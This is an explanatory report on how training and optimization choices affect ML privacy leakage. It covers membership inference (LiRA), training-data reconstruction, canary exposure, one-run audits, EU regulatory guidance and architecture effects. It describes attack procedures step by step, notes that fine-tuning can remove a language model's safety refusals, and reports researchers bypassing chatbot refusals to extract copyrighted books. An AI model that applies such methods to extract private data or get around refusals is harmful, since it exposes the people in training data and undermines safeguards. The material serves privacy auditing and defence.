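# How Training and Optimization Choices Create Security Risks in Machine Learning Models

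## What training choices decide, and what an attacker can gain from them

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier, for instance, takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each possible label. A training program runs the model on many examples and automatically adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples well.

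The engineers who train a model choose its data and a training recipe, which includes the architecture (the layout of the function), the measure of error, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, the starting weights, and the length of the run. Engineers usually judge a recipe by the accuracy it produces, but the recipe also affects how much the finished model reveals about its training data and how easily someone can make it misbehave.

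### The training loop

Training starts from initial weights that are either random or taken from an earlier model. The loss measures how wrong the model's outputs are. For classifiers, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The program moves every weight a little in the opposite direction and repeats:

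θ_new = θ − η (∇L(θ) + λθ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and ∇L for its gradient. The learning rate η sets the step size. The last term is weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, and λ sets its strength. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, weight decay alone shrinks each weight by 0.005% per step.

Computing the gradient over a whole dataset is slow, so the program estimates it from a small random batch of examples at each step. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). An epoch is one pass through all the data, so 25,600 images in batches of 256 make 100 steps per epoch. Other optimizers, such as Adam and Muon, transform the gradient before taking the step. Learning rate, batch size and weight decay are hyperparameters, settings that engineers fix before the run begins.

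Engineers also keep some examples out of training. Training loss can keep falling throughout the run, while the loss on these held-out examples often stops falling and may then rise. With early stopping, engineers end the run when held-out performance stops improving and keep the best checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights.

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) used a typical training recipe in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They used SGD with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and then declined, a batch size of 256 and a weight decay of 0.0005. Training ran for at most 100 epochs and stopped early if 20 epochs passed without improvement.

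Their second recipe used the same pictures and architecture but did more to prevent overfitting, the tendency to fit the training examples better than new ones. It doubled the weight decay and added dropout, which switches off a random 10% of a layer's units at each step. It also altered the training pictures more heavily, with rotations, color changes and patches pasted from one picture into another.

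### Why the recipe matters apart from the data

The two recipes produced models with similar accuracy on test pictures, 93.63% for the first and 94.09% for the second. But the average loss on test pictures was 71 times the average loss on training pictures under the first recipe, and 1.88 times under the second. Jebreel and Sánchez then ran an attack that tries to tell which pictures a model trained on. With the threshold set so that the attack wrongly flagged one in a thousand pictures the model had not trained on, it identified 10.3% of the training pictures under the first recipe and 2.7% under the second.

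Two runs can fit the same data and still differ this much because modern networks are overparameterized. They have far more weights than training examples, so many different settings of the weights fit the data. For example, suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and target 2. Every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits the example perfectly. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and from (2, −2) it ends at (3, −1). Both models have zero training loss, but for the new input (1, 0) the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 3.

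The data allowed more than one perfect fit, and the starting weights determined which one training reached. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) gives the general result for linear models with a squared loss, where gradient descent in very small steps ends at the perfect fit closest to the starting weights.

Implicit bias is an optimizer's tendency to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit the training data equally well. This preference comes from how the algorithm updates the parameters, not from an explicit term in the loss. Researchers first studied it to explain why overparameterized networks work on new data. Vardi described it as not well understood for some practical architectures, including ResNets.

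The choice of optimizer also affects privacy. Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, trained classifiers with three optimizers and tried to reconstruct the training images from the weights. Reconstruction worked least well on models trained with Adam. Muon generally gave the clearest images, followed by SGD, although in some settings the two were equal or SGD's were clearer.

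### What an attacker can gain

Attacks differ in the access they need. A black-box attacker can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, as anyone who downloads a published model does, and can also run black-box attacks.

**Membership inference** is an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. If a model was trained on data from a study of one disease, learning that someone's record was used to train it suggests that the person has the disease. An attacker only needs to query the model, because models tend to give more confident outputs on examples they were trained on. Jebreel and Sánchez report that access to the weights helps only marginally, since the final loss on a record is the strongest single clue to its membership.

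**Reconstruction** recovers training examples, and its best-known form requires the model's weights. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim et al., 2022) did this for image classifiers by exploiting implicit bias, the optimizer's tendency to reach certain kinds of solution. An attacker who knows this tendency can search for training examples that would have led to the model's weights. The equations used in this search include only examples on the margin, those closest to being misclassified. In Habani and colleagues' version, the attacker knows the final weights, the architecture and the type of optimizer, and doesn't need to query the model or know the number of training examples.

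In simple settings, an attacker can also recover training examples by querying the model. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) recovered one-of-a-kind examples from classifiers trained on synthetic data, using attacks as basic as searching for the input that the model most confidently assigns to a class.

In an **extraction** attack, an attacker can use queries alone to make a generative model, such as a chatbot, output passages of its training text. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) cites an estimate that attackers could extract at least 0.852% of the training data of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT in 2023. The recovered text included personal addresses.

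**Adversarial examples** are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model misclassifies them. An attacker with the weights can compute how the loss responds to each pixel and change the pixels to raise it, whereas training changes the weights to lower it. Without the weights, the attacker can query the model many times to find an example that works, or build one on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target.

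**Loss of safety training** affects language models trained to refuse harmful requests. Further training, or fine-tuning, can weaken or remove these refusals. An attacker needs the model's weights, or access to a provider's service that fines-tunes it on customers' data, to do this deliberately. A well-meaning customer can also do it by accident, and anyone who can query the resulting model can then get answers it would previously have refused.

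Most of these weaknesses are side effects of training recipes that engineers chose for accuracy, speed or cost. This report mainly covers these accidental weaknesses. A separate section covers how a supplier of training code, starting weights or random numbers can tamper with a recipe.

### How much memorization accuracy requires

The second CIFAR-10 recipe cut the attack's success by roughly three quarters without reducing accuracy. It is harder to know whether a better recipe could cut it to zero, because high accuracy may require some memorization. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) makes the standard argument for this.

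The argument starts from the variety in real data. Pictures labeled "bird" show many species, from different angles and against different backgrounds. A few kinds of example are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail, so many kinds appear exactly once in a training set. If the rest of the data gives no hint of the right label for such a kind, the model can label future examples of it correctly only by memorizing the label of the one it has seen.

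Memorizing the label improves accuracy if the true frequency of that kind of example is around 1 in n, because the kind will then turn up again often enough. If it is far rarer, the label is useless. The training set contains one example in either case, so the training algorithm cannot distinguish the two and has to memorize the useless labels to keep the useful ones.

Feldman measures memorization of an example's label as the probability that a model trained on the full dataset labels the example correctly, minus the same probability when the example is left out of training. A score near 1 means that the model gets the label right only because it was trained on that example.

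In the basic version of the model, where all labels are correct, the cost of refusing to memorize is then:

error ≥ best achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong)

The factor τ is the average true frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. Feldman calculates τ for n = 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/n. Multiplying the number of these examples by τ shows that their kinds make up about 8% of new examples. With ten classes, a random guess is right a tenth of the time, so a model that only guesses on these kinds has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible model, whose error is about 15%.

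How much accuracy a model loses when memorization is limited depends on the data. If no kind has a frequency near 1/n, the drop is negligible. In another of Feldman's examples, with 5,000 kinds, halving the ability to memorize lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points with 50,000 training examples and about 3.5 points with 10,000. Small groups therefore lose more accuracy than large ones when a training recipe limits memorization.

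Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the effect in real data by training 2,000 models on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a benchmark of about 1.3 million photographs. They gave each photograph a memorization score, which is the difference in accuracy on that photograph between models trained with and without it. About 32% of the photographs scored 0.3 or more. Removing them from training lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random set of the same size.

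That gap is modest, but the individual matches are more persuasive. In the test set, 1,462 photographs (2.92%) depended noticeably on a memorized training photograph of the same class, and for 1,298 of them, only one training photograph had a significant influence.

The argument is a limited guide to leakage because it concerns labels, and a model can store the label of a rare picture without storing the picture. For certain idealized tasks, Brown and colleagues proved the stronger result that every sufficiently accurate algorithm must encode nearly all the information in a large share of its training examples, including irrelevant details. Their proofs do not show that an attacker could recover that information efficiently. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

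More data also reduces how much an accurate model must memorize. One of the problems Feldman and colleagues analyzed was recognizing a cluster of points in d dimensions from n examples. In that problem, an accurate model must retain on the order of d/n bits of surplus information about its training data. With ten times as many examples of a kind, the model must memorize roughly a tenth as much. For a fixed dataset, no training method can go below that minimum and stay accurate.

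Training choices can still change a good deal of the leakage above this minimum. Feldman's argument explains why a model needs to label rare examples correctly, but it doesn't explain why the model would be far more confident on its training data in general than on other data. Membership inference exploits that difference in confidence. The model trained with the second CIFAR-10 recipe still classified 98.78% of its training pictures correctly, compared with 99.94% for the first.

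CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the stronger recipe cut the share of members identified on this dataset from 15.8% to 3.1%, while test accuracy fell slightly, from 69.30% to 68.24%. Accuracy on the training images fell by 17 points, so most of the extra fitting had done little for test accuracy. However, the heavier image alteration has benefits of its own, which may hide some of the accuracy lost by memorizing less.

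In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly. They gave every training picture a random extra label, which a network can predict only by recognizing the individual picture, and penalized the network for retaining the information needed to predict it. On ImageNet the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100 it lowered test accuracy, and on a version of ImageNet where many classes have few pictures, the model stopped recognizing those classes. When they trained on subsets of ImageNet, the penalty helped only if the subset was large. Feldman's argument predicts this pattern.

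Becker and colleagues also found that a penalty on the network's last layer pushed some of the memorization into earlier layers. An attacker who has the weights may therefore still find traces of individual pictures, even when the model's output shows no sign of them.

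## Measuring what a trained model leaks

An engineer who wants to reduce leakage needs a way to measure it first. Test accuracy did not show the difference between the two CIFAR-10 recipes, and the gap between training and test accuracy can also be misleading. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with various architectures, optimizers and image alterations. Some had identical gaps between training and test accuracy, yet one was 100 times as vulnerable to membership inference as another.

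### Why average accuracy misleads

The simplest membership attack labels a record as a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. Carlini and colleagues tested this attack on a classifier with 92% test accuracy, using equal numbers of members and non-members. The attack was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so the model appears to leak information about its training set.

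The attack was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members of the training set. It correctly identified all of the 1% with the highest loss as non-members. Its 60% accuracy came from recognizing non-members, which does little harm to the people in the training set.

A hypothetical example from the same paper shows how average accuracy can hide a privacy risk. Attack A identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both average 50.05% accuracy, but B is useless, while A exposes one person in a thousand.

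Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate (TPR), which is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of non-members that it flags. They fix the FPR at a low value, often 0.1%, and compare attacks by their TPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, the loss attack had a TPR of 0.0% despite its 60% accuracy, while flagging records at random gives a TPR of 0.1%.

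### The Likelihood-Ratio Attack

The loss attack fails because it uses one threshold for every record. A clear photograph of a truck gets a low loss from almost any competent model, whether or not the model trained on it. A strange photograph may get a high loss from every model except those that trained on it. The Likelihood-Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, judges each record against its own history:

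1. The attacker trains many shadow models, which imitate the target model, on random halves of a similar dataset. With 256 shadow models, 128 have trained on any given record and 128 have not.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker takes the probability p that it gives the record's correct label and converts it to log(p/(1−p)). Raw probabilities pile up near 0 and 1, but the converted scores roughly follow a bell curve. A probability of 0.99 becomes 4.6, and 0.9999 becomes 9.2.
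3. The attacker fits one bell curve (a Gaussian) to the scores from models that trained on the record and another to the scores from models that did not. Each curve needs only a mean and a variance.
4. The attacker queries the target model, converts its probability in the same way, and divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second. The result is the likelihood ratio.
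5. If the ratio is above a threshold, the attacker flags the record as a member. A higher threshold gives a lower FPR.

Suppose the scores for one picture average 7 with a standard deviation of 1 among models trained on it, and 4 with a standard deviation of 1.5 among models not trained on it. The target model gives the correct label a probability of 0.999, which converts to a score of 6.9. That score is about ten times as likely if the target model was trained on the picture as if it was not.

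LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test finds more true members at the same FPR when both distributions are known exactly. LiRA only approximates this ideal, because it reduces the model to one score per record and assumes the scores are Gaussian.

At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100. The best earlier attacks that Carlini and colleagues re-ran found 2.2% and 7.4%. Part of LiRA's advantage came from querying the model on shifted and mirrored copies of each image, since training had used such copies. Without these extra queries, it found 5.6% of members on CIFAR-10.

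An outside attacker has to guess the training recipe, but a wrong guess often weakens the attack only slightly. Against a ResNet-34 model, using shadow models with a different number of layers lowered the attack's true-positive rate from 5% to 4%. An engineer auditing a model in-house knows the recipe and can run the attack at full strength.

The main obstacle is compute time. Jebreel and Sánchez needed about 7 minutes to train one CIFAR-10 model and about 29 hours to train 256 shadow models. Offline LiRA takes less compute. It trains shadow models only on data that excludes the target record, then checks whether the target model's confidence is unusually high compared with theirs. Carlini and colleagues found that its TPR was at most a fifth lower than the full attack's. Jebreel and Sánchez saw a much larger drop on CIFAR-10, from 10.3% to 3.3% under their first recipe and from 2.7% to 0.5%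 under their second. A low TPR from offline LiRA is therefore weak evidence that a recipe is safe.

As a quick first check that needs no shadow models, an engineer can compute the loss ratio, the average test loss divided by the average training loss. Across 41 configurations, Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA's success rose steadily with this ratio, and that models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable. However, a very low ratio can also mean that the model has learned too little from its data.

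### How far to trust a flagged record

TPR and FPR do not give the probability that a flagged record really was in the training set. That probability is called precision, and it also depends on π, the share of members among the records the attacker is checking:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

LiRA had a TPR of 2.7% at an FPR of 0.1% against the second CIFAR-10 recipe. At these rates, if half of 100,000 candidates are members, the attack correctly flags 1,350 people and wrongly flags 50, so its precision is about 96%. If only 1% are members, it correctly flags 27 and wrongly flags 99, and its precision falls to about 21%. Someone who wants to know which residents of a city took part in a medical study is much closer to the second case.

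The calculation also assumes that the attacker can achieve an FPR of exactly 0.1%. Most earlier evaluations chose the threshold using the target model's own training records, which an outsider does not have. Jebreel and Sánchez instead gave the attacker the median of the thresholds that worked on the other shadow models. Precision on CIFAR-10, with a threshold meant to give an FPR of 0.1%, was then:

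| Training recipe | Half of candidates are members | 10% are members | 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recipe | 99.0% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| Second recipe, with more regularization | 95.4% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| Pretrained network, fine-tuned | 83.8% | 37.3% | 5.2% |

Borrowed thresholds were less reliable at stricter settings. With a target FPR of 0.001%, the actual FPR under the second recipe averaged 0.033% and varied greatly between models. When 1% of candidates were members, precision was 66.5%, whereas a threshold set on the target's own records produced no false positives. The first recipe was hardly affected, with a precision of 94.7%, because its models are so overconfident on their training images that an approximate threshold is enough.

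A company auditing its own model knows which records it trained on, so it can set LiRA's threshold exactly and treat the result as an upper bound on how well an outsider could do with the same attack.

Jebreel and Sánchez also checked whether LiRA flags the same records when the whole experiment is repeated. They ran it 12 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. At an FPR of 0.001%, about half of the pictures flagged in either of two runs were flagged in both. Across all 12 runs, 4,833 pictures were flagged at least once, but only 367 (7.6%) were flagged every time. At an FPR of 0.1%, 15.2% of the pictures flagged at least once were flagged every time.

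LiRA's ranking of records was steadier. The rank correlation between runs was about 83%, where 100% would mean an identical order. Most of the disagreement came from pictures near the cutoff. When a picture missed the top 1% in one run but made it in at least one other, it was still in the first run's top 6% about 90% of the time. Taking the top 2.24% of the ranking selected 368 pictures in every run, the same number as the strict threshold, but only 2,280 pictures in at least one run.

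LiRA therefore works better for ranking records than for definitively identifying exposed people. An engineer looking for the records most in need of protection should take a broad slice of the ranking or combine several runs. LiRA also remains useful for comparing recipes, because the share of members it finds is fairly stable across runs. That share varied by about 0.6 percentage points between models trained with the first recipe and 0.7 points with the second, while the two recipes were more than 7 points apart. The disagreement between runs does not make any particular model safe, because an attacker targets one fixed model, not an average over retrainings.

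### Planted secrets in language models

An auditor can directly measure how much easier a language model makes it to guess a secret from its training text. Carlini, Liu and colleagues did this in *The Secret Sharer* (2018) with canaries, random secrets that an auditor plants in the training data. A typical canary was "The random number is" followed by nine random digits.

After training, the auditor computes how probable the model finds the planted sentence and every alternative with different digits, then sorts them from most to least probable. The exposure score comes from the canary's position in that list:

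exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

A nine-digit secret has a billion possible values, so its maximum exposure is about 30, reached when the planted number ranks first. A rank of one million gives an exposure of about 10, so the model has narrowed the search a thousandfold. A secret that the model has not memorized typically has an exposure of around 1.

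Scoring a billion candidates is slow, so the researchers scored a sample and estimated exposure by fitting a curve to the results. These estimates can exceed the true maximum. The researchers then trained models to the same accuracy with different settings and tried to extract the canary from each. Extraction always worked when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

Exposure can reveal differences in memorization between training recipes that produce similarly accurate models. Carlini and colleagues planted a sequence of eight random words five times in a collection of Wikipedia text and trained many models on it with different hyperparameters. The most accurate model had memorized the sequence well enough for it to be extracted, while others of similar accuracy had memorized it less. An engineer who measured both accuracy and exposure could choose a model that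 leaks much less and is only slightly less accurate.

They also tested Smart Compose, Google's email-completion model, which was trained on the emails of millions of users. Even a canary that appeared 10,000 times among about a billion sequences reached an exposure of only about 10, far too low for it to be extracted. Canaries that appeared only once had negligible exposure.

Models can leak real secrets too. The same researchers trained small models on the emails of individual Enron employees, which a US regulator had made public. They could extract three of the ten social security and credit card numbers in the emails. One was a social security number with an exposure of 32, but they could not extract a credit card number with an exposure of 36. Card numbers have many more possible values, so a score of 36 still leaves a long list of candidates. Exposure scores are therefore comparable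 only between secrets of the same format.

A top rank also does not mean that the model will produce the secret when prompted, so *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) measures both exposure and recovery in fine-tuned language models. In the nine-digit experiment, the model ranked the planted number first but would have begun with the wrong digit if asked to continue the sentence. Someone who already knew the first few digits could still have obtained the rest.

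### Comparing models trained on two halves of the data

Canaries show how a model treats random strings, which may differ from how it treats a patient's diagnosis or a student's address. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, proposed a measure for real records called the target reference advantage (TRA). They split a dataset at random into two halves and train one model on each, using the same recipe. For a record in the first half, the TRA of each token (a word or part of a word) is:

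TRA = log(probability under the model trained on this half) − log(probability under the model trained on the other half)

The TRA is the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a token, averaged over the tokens of interest, such as those of a phone number. If the model trained on the record gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.5 and the other model gives 0.05, the TRA is log 10, or about 2.3. Both models can learn what phone numbers look like, but that raises both probabilities and cancels out in the ratio, so the TRA measures the advantage from seeing this particular record. The auditor has to keep all copies of a secret in the same half of the split, since otherwise both models could memorize it and the TRA would not show the leak.

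When the average covers every token that the model trains on, the expected TRA equals test loss minus training loss, which engineers already track. Averaging over only the sensitive tokens adds information, because a small average gap over a whole document can hide a large gap on a single phone number.

TRA requires training two models, whereas Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 to compute their memorization scores. However, each TRA model trains on only half the data. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models memorize more when the training set is smaller, so TRA may overstate what a model trained on the full dataset would leak. Engineers can also add a TRA-based penalty to the training loss.

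Test prompts must also leave out the secret, because a model can copy it from the prompt without having memorized it. In one test, models learned to extract contact details from long job-application files. They were then given only the applicant's name and application number, without the file, so they could answer only from memory.

Alongside TRA, they used exposure and two scores based on the probability the released model assigns to the secret. They judged most of their comparisons by how well each score separated training secrets from unseen ones, averaged over all thresholds. Such an average can hide severe leakage for a few people, a weakness Carlini, Chien and colleagues described for membership attacks.

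### Auditing with a single training run

Training hundreds of shadow models is impractical for large models, and even two may be too many. Recent audits instead use one training run with many canaries, as *Detectability without Interference* (2026) describes. The auditor prepares a set of canaries and flips a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary, guesses from the scores which ones were included, and checks the guesses against the coin flips. Each canary is a separate experiment, so one model provides many comparisons between included and excluded records.

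*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) gives an example with 500 CIFAR-10 images that have random wrong labels. The auditor scores each image by the model's loss on its wrong label. The auditor then guesses that some images were included in training and others were excluded, and makes no guess about the rest.

Mislabeled pictures make good canaries because a model is unlikely to predict a picture's wrong label unless it trained on that picture. In their LiRA paper, Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 mislabeled pictures to CIFAR-10 and found them far easier to detect than ordinary training pictures. An audit that uses such canaries therefore measures close to the worst-case leakage and provides little information about how much a typical record leaks.

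An audit usually gives a lower bound on epsilon, the number that sets the strength of a differential privacy guarantee. Such a guarantee limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training, and so how often an attacker can correctly guess whether that record was used. If the auditor guesses right more often than a claimed epsilon allows, the claim is false. A low bound is harder to interpret, because the training recipe may be private or the canaries may have been hard to detect.

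One-run audits can give looser bounds than audits that train many models, according to *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), but they need less compute, which makes them practical for larger models. That paper tries to narrow the gap by adjusting the canaries' pixels to make them easier to detect. *Detectability without Interference* picks its starting canaries from the dataset with influence functions, which estimate how much each example affects the trained model. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) proves that canary scores approach a Gaussian distribution under a common form of differentially private training, and uses this to get a bound from one run.

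### Extracting books from production models

All of these tests need control over the training data or knowledge of what was in it. Outsiders studying a commercial chatbot usually have neither and can only send it queries. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested what such queries can recover. In August and September 2025, they gave four chatbot models the opening words of well-known books, asked them to continue the text, and then kept asking for more.

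Near-verbatim recall is the share of a book's words that a model reproduces in long, nearly exact passages. A program finds matching passages in the book and the model's output, joins those separated by only a few differing words, and discards any with fewer than 100 matching words. It counts only passages that appear in the same order as in the book. Passages this long are very unlikely to match by chance, so they are strong evidence that the model memorized the text.

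Near-verbatim recall of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 at first refused to continue the text, and the researchers measured their recall after bypassing the refusals. Even 4.0% amounts to about 3,200 words. Extraction cost about $120 for Claude and $2.44 for Gemini.

Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. The researchers mostly chose books that another model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorized heavily, so the results do not show how much of a typical book these models retain. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and none could continue it.

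The figures are lower bounds on memorization. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, and the researchers recovered more of its memorized text when they restarted at the beginning of each chapter. They used different output settings for each model and warn against ranking the models by these results.

A query-only test also cannot show which training setting caused a leak. The four models differ in training data, size, recipe and safeguards, and a low score may mean only that the model refused. To attribute a leak to one setting, a researcher has to train models on the same data, changing only that setting, and run the same test on each.

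### What European regulators ask for

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have a reason to show that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, dated December 17, 2024. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* quotes the Board's view that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". National authorities have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

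*EDPB publishes opinion on processing of personal data*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, describes the European Data Protection Board's test. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board gave no numerical threshold for "insignificant".

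Fox Rothschild's *How anonymous is your AI model* (2024), another law firm's summary, lists reducing overfitting and using privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy among the training methods that count in a developer's favor. According to the summary, the developer should also document its work and test the model against well-known, state-of-the-art attacks, including membership inference, regurgitation of training data and reconstruction. The summary in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) describes its list of methods as "non-prescriptive and non-exhaustive", so no single technique or test score is decisive.

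The resistance a model needs also depends on who can access it. Gilbert + Tobin's *Training and deploying AI within the GDPR framework* quotes the Board as saying that the assessment may differ between a public model and one that only employees can use. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot rely on query tests alone to show that direct extraction is unlikely.

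## Choosing the architecture and the size of the model

Engineers choose an architecture and its size before making most other training decisions. A fair comparison of architectures needs networks of similar accuracy, since otherwise one may leak less only because it has learned less.

### Convolutional networks and Transformers

Most image classifiers belong to one of two families. A convolutional network (CNN), such as ResNet, slides small filters across the image, so each unit responds to a small area. A Transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention layers, which combine information from many patches at once. Chatbots are also built on Transformers.

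*How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2022) compares CNNs with Transformers of similar size, pairing ResNet-50 (23.5 million weights) with Swin-T (27.5 million) and ResNet-101 (42.5 million) with Swin-S (48.8 million). For the membership inference tests, all four networks were trained with the same optimizer, learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs, and each correctly classified more than 99% of its training images.

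The researchers ran LiRA and attribute inference, an attack that uses a network's internal representation of a picture to infer a property the network was not trained to predict. Here the networks classified faces by gender, and the attacker tried to infer race.

| Measure | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ResNet-101 | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, test accuracy | 87.2% | 86.3% | 87.1% | 86.4% |
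| CIFAR-10, members found at 0.1% FPR | 3.2% | 3.7% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-100, test accuracy | 56.3% | 60.0% | 56.5% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100, members found at 0.1% FPR | 23.8% | 28.5% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Faces, accuracy of the race attack | 68.5% | 73.1% | 62.9% | 73.7% |

The Transformers leaked more in every comparison. On CIFAR-10 the gap in members found was about half a percentage point, and results for a single network varied by 0.25 to 0.41 points between runs. The CIFAR-100 gaps of 5 and 10 points are much larger than that variation, although the Transformers were also more accurate on that dataset.

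Zhang and colleagues argue that overfitting does not explain the difference, because Transformers leaked more than CNNs with the same gap between training and test accuracy. But the LiRA experiments showed that this gap is a poor guide to leakage. Zhang and colleagues also used the same recipe for both architectures, one that followed modern practice for training Transformers, and a different recipe might change the ranking. In Jebreel and Sánchez's experiments, changing only the training recipe of a ResNet-18 affected leakage on CIFAR-10 far more than the choice of architecture did in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

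*Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a membership detector trained only on fine-tuned Transformers. The detector also worked, without further training, on state-space, linear-attention and gated recurrent language models. The paper concludes that the risk comes from cross-entropy training itself, so changing the architecture does not remove it. The result shows that other architectures leak too, but it does not rank them by how much they leak.

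In *Learnability and Privacy Vulnerability Are Entangled in a Few Critical Weights*, Fang and Kim (2026) attacked a ResNet-18 and a vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Averaged over all thresholds, LiRA was slightly more successful against the ResNet, while a newer attack called RMIA was more successful against the Transformer. The ResNet was 79% accurate and the Transformer only 56%, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of architecture alone.

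### Gradient inversion and the design features behind it

The largest difference that Zhang and colleagues found was in **gradient inversion**, an attack that reconstructs training examples from gradients. It applies to federated learning, where several devices or institutions train one model together. Each participant keeps its data, computes gradients on it and sends only the gradients to a central server. Someone who controls the server or intercepts the traffic can then proceed as follows:

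1. Start with a meaningless dummy picture.
2. Compute the gradient that this picture would produce in the model.
3. Change the picture to bring its gradient closer to the one the participant sent.
4. Repeat, for 3,000 steps in these experiments.

The attack needs the gradient from a particular batch, so it does not work on a finished model alone. It matters only where participants share gradients or an attacker can obtain them some other way.

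On CIFAR-10, the pictures recovered from the two Transformers had an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.99, where 1 means identical. For the two ResNets, it was below 0.1.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues turned ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt-T in 14 steps. ConvNeXt-T is a CNN that borrows many Transformer features but has no attention layers. They repeated the attack after each step, and three changes made it much more successful:

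- **Cutting the picture into patches in the first layers.** The average squared error of the reconstructions fell from 1.53 to 0.90.
- **Removing most activation layers.** These layers apply a non-linear function between the others and appear to discard information the attacker needs. The error fell from 1.05 to 0.02.
- **Replacing batch normalization with layer normalization.** Both rescale the signals inside the network. Batch normalization uses statistics from the whole batch, and layer normalization uses each example separately. The error fell from 0.020 to 0.005.

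The steps were cumulative, so the size of each effect may depend on their order. In separate tests, these features also made membership and attribute inference easier. The full conversion raised test accuracy from 82.2% to 85.2%, so some of the features that increase leakage may also improve the model.

Attention also seems to matter. When the attacker had gradients from only one part of a Transformer, those from the attention layers gave better reconstructions than those from most other parts, though gradients from the first layers gave the best. But ConvNeXt-T, a CNN without attention layers, also leaked heavily. A simpler membership attack was right 74.7% of the time against it, compared with 69.0% for Swin-T and 63.9% for ResNet-50, so a CNN is not necessarily safe just because it lacks attention.

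### How the number of parameters affects leakage

*Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) proves that larger models can leak more in linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. The model it studies has more weights (p) than training examples (n), so it fits every training label exactly, including the random noise. Among the perfect fits, it uses the one with the smallest weights.

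The attacker in this analysis sees the model's prediction for a record but not the true label. For a training record, the prediction equals the noisy label, so it varies as much as the labels do. For a new record, the prediction shrinks toward zero as p grows. The attacker can therefore guess that a record was in the training set if its prediction is far from zero.

They measured success by membership advantage, which is TPR minus FPR. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Suppose the noise is as strong as the true signal and the data have far more features than the model uses. The formulas in the paper then reduce to:

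variance of predictions for training records = 2

variance of predictions for new records = 2 / (p/n − 1)

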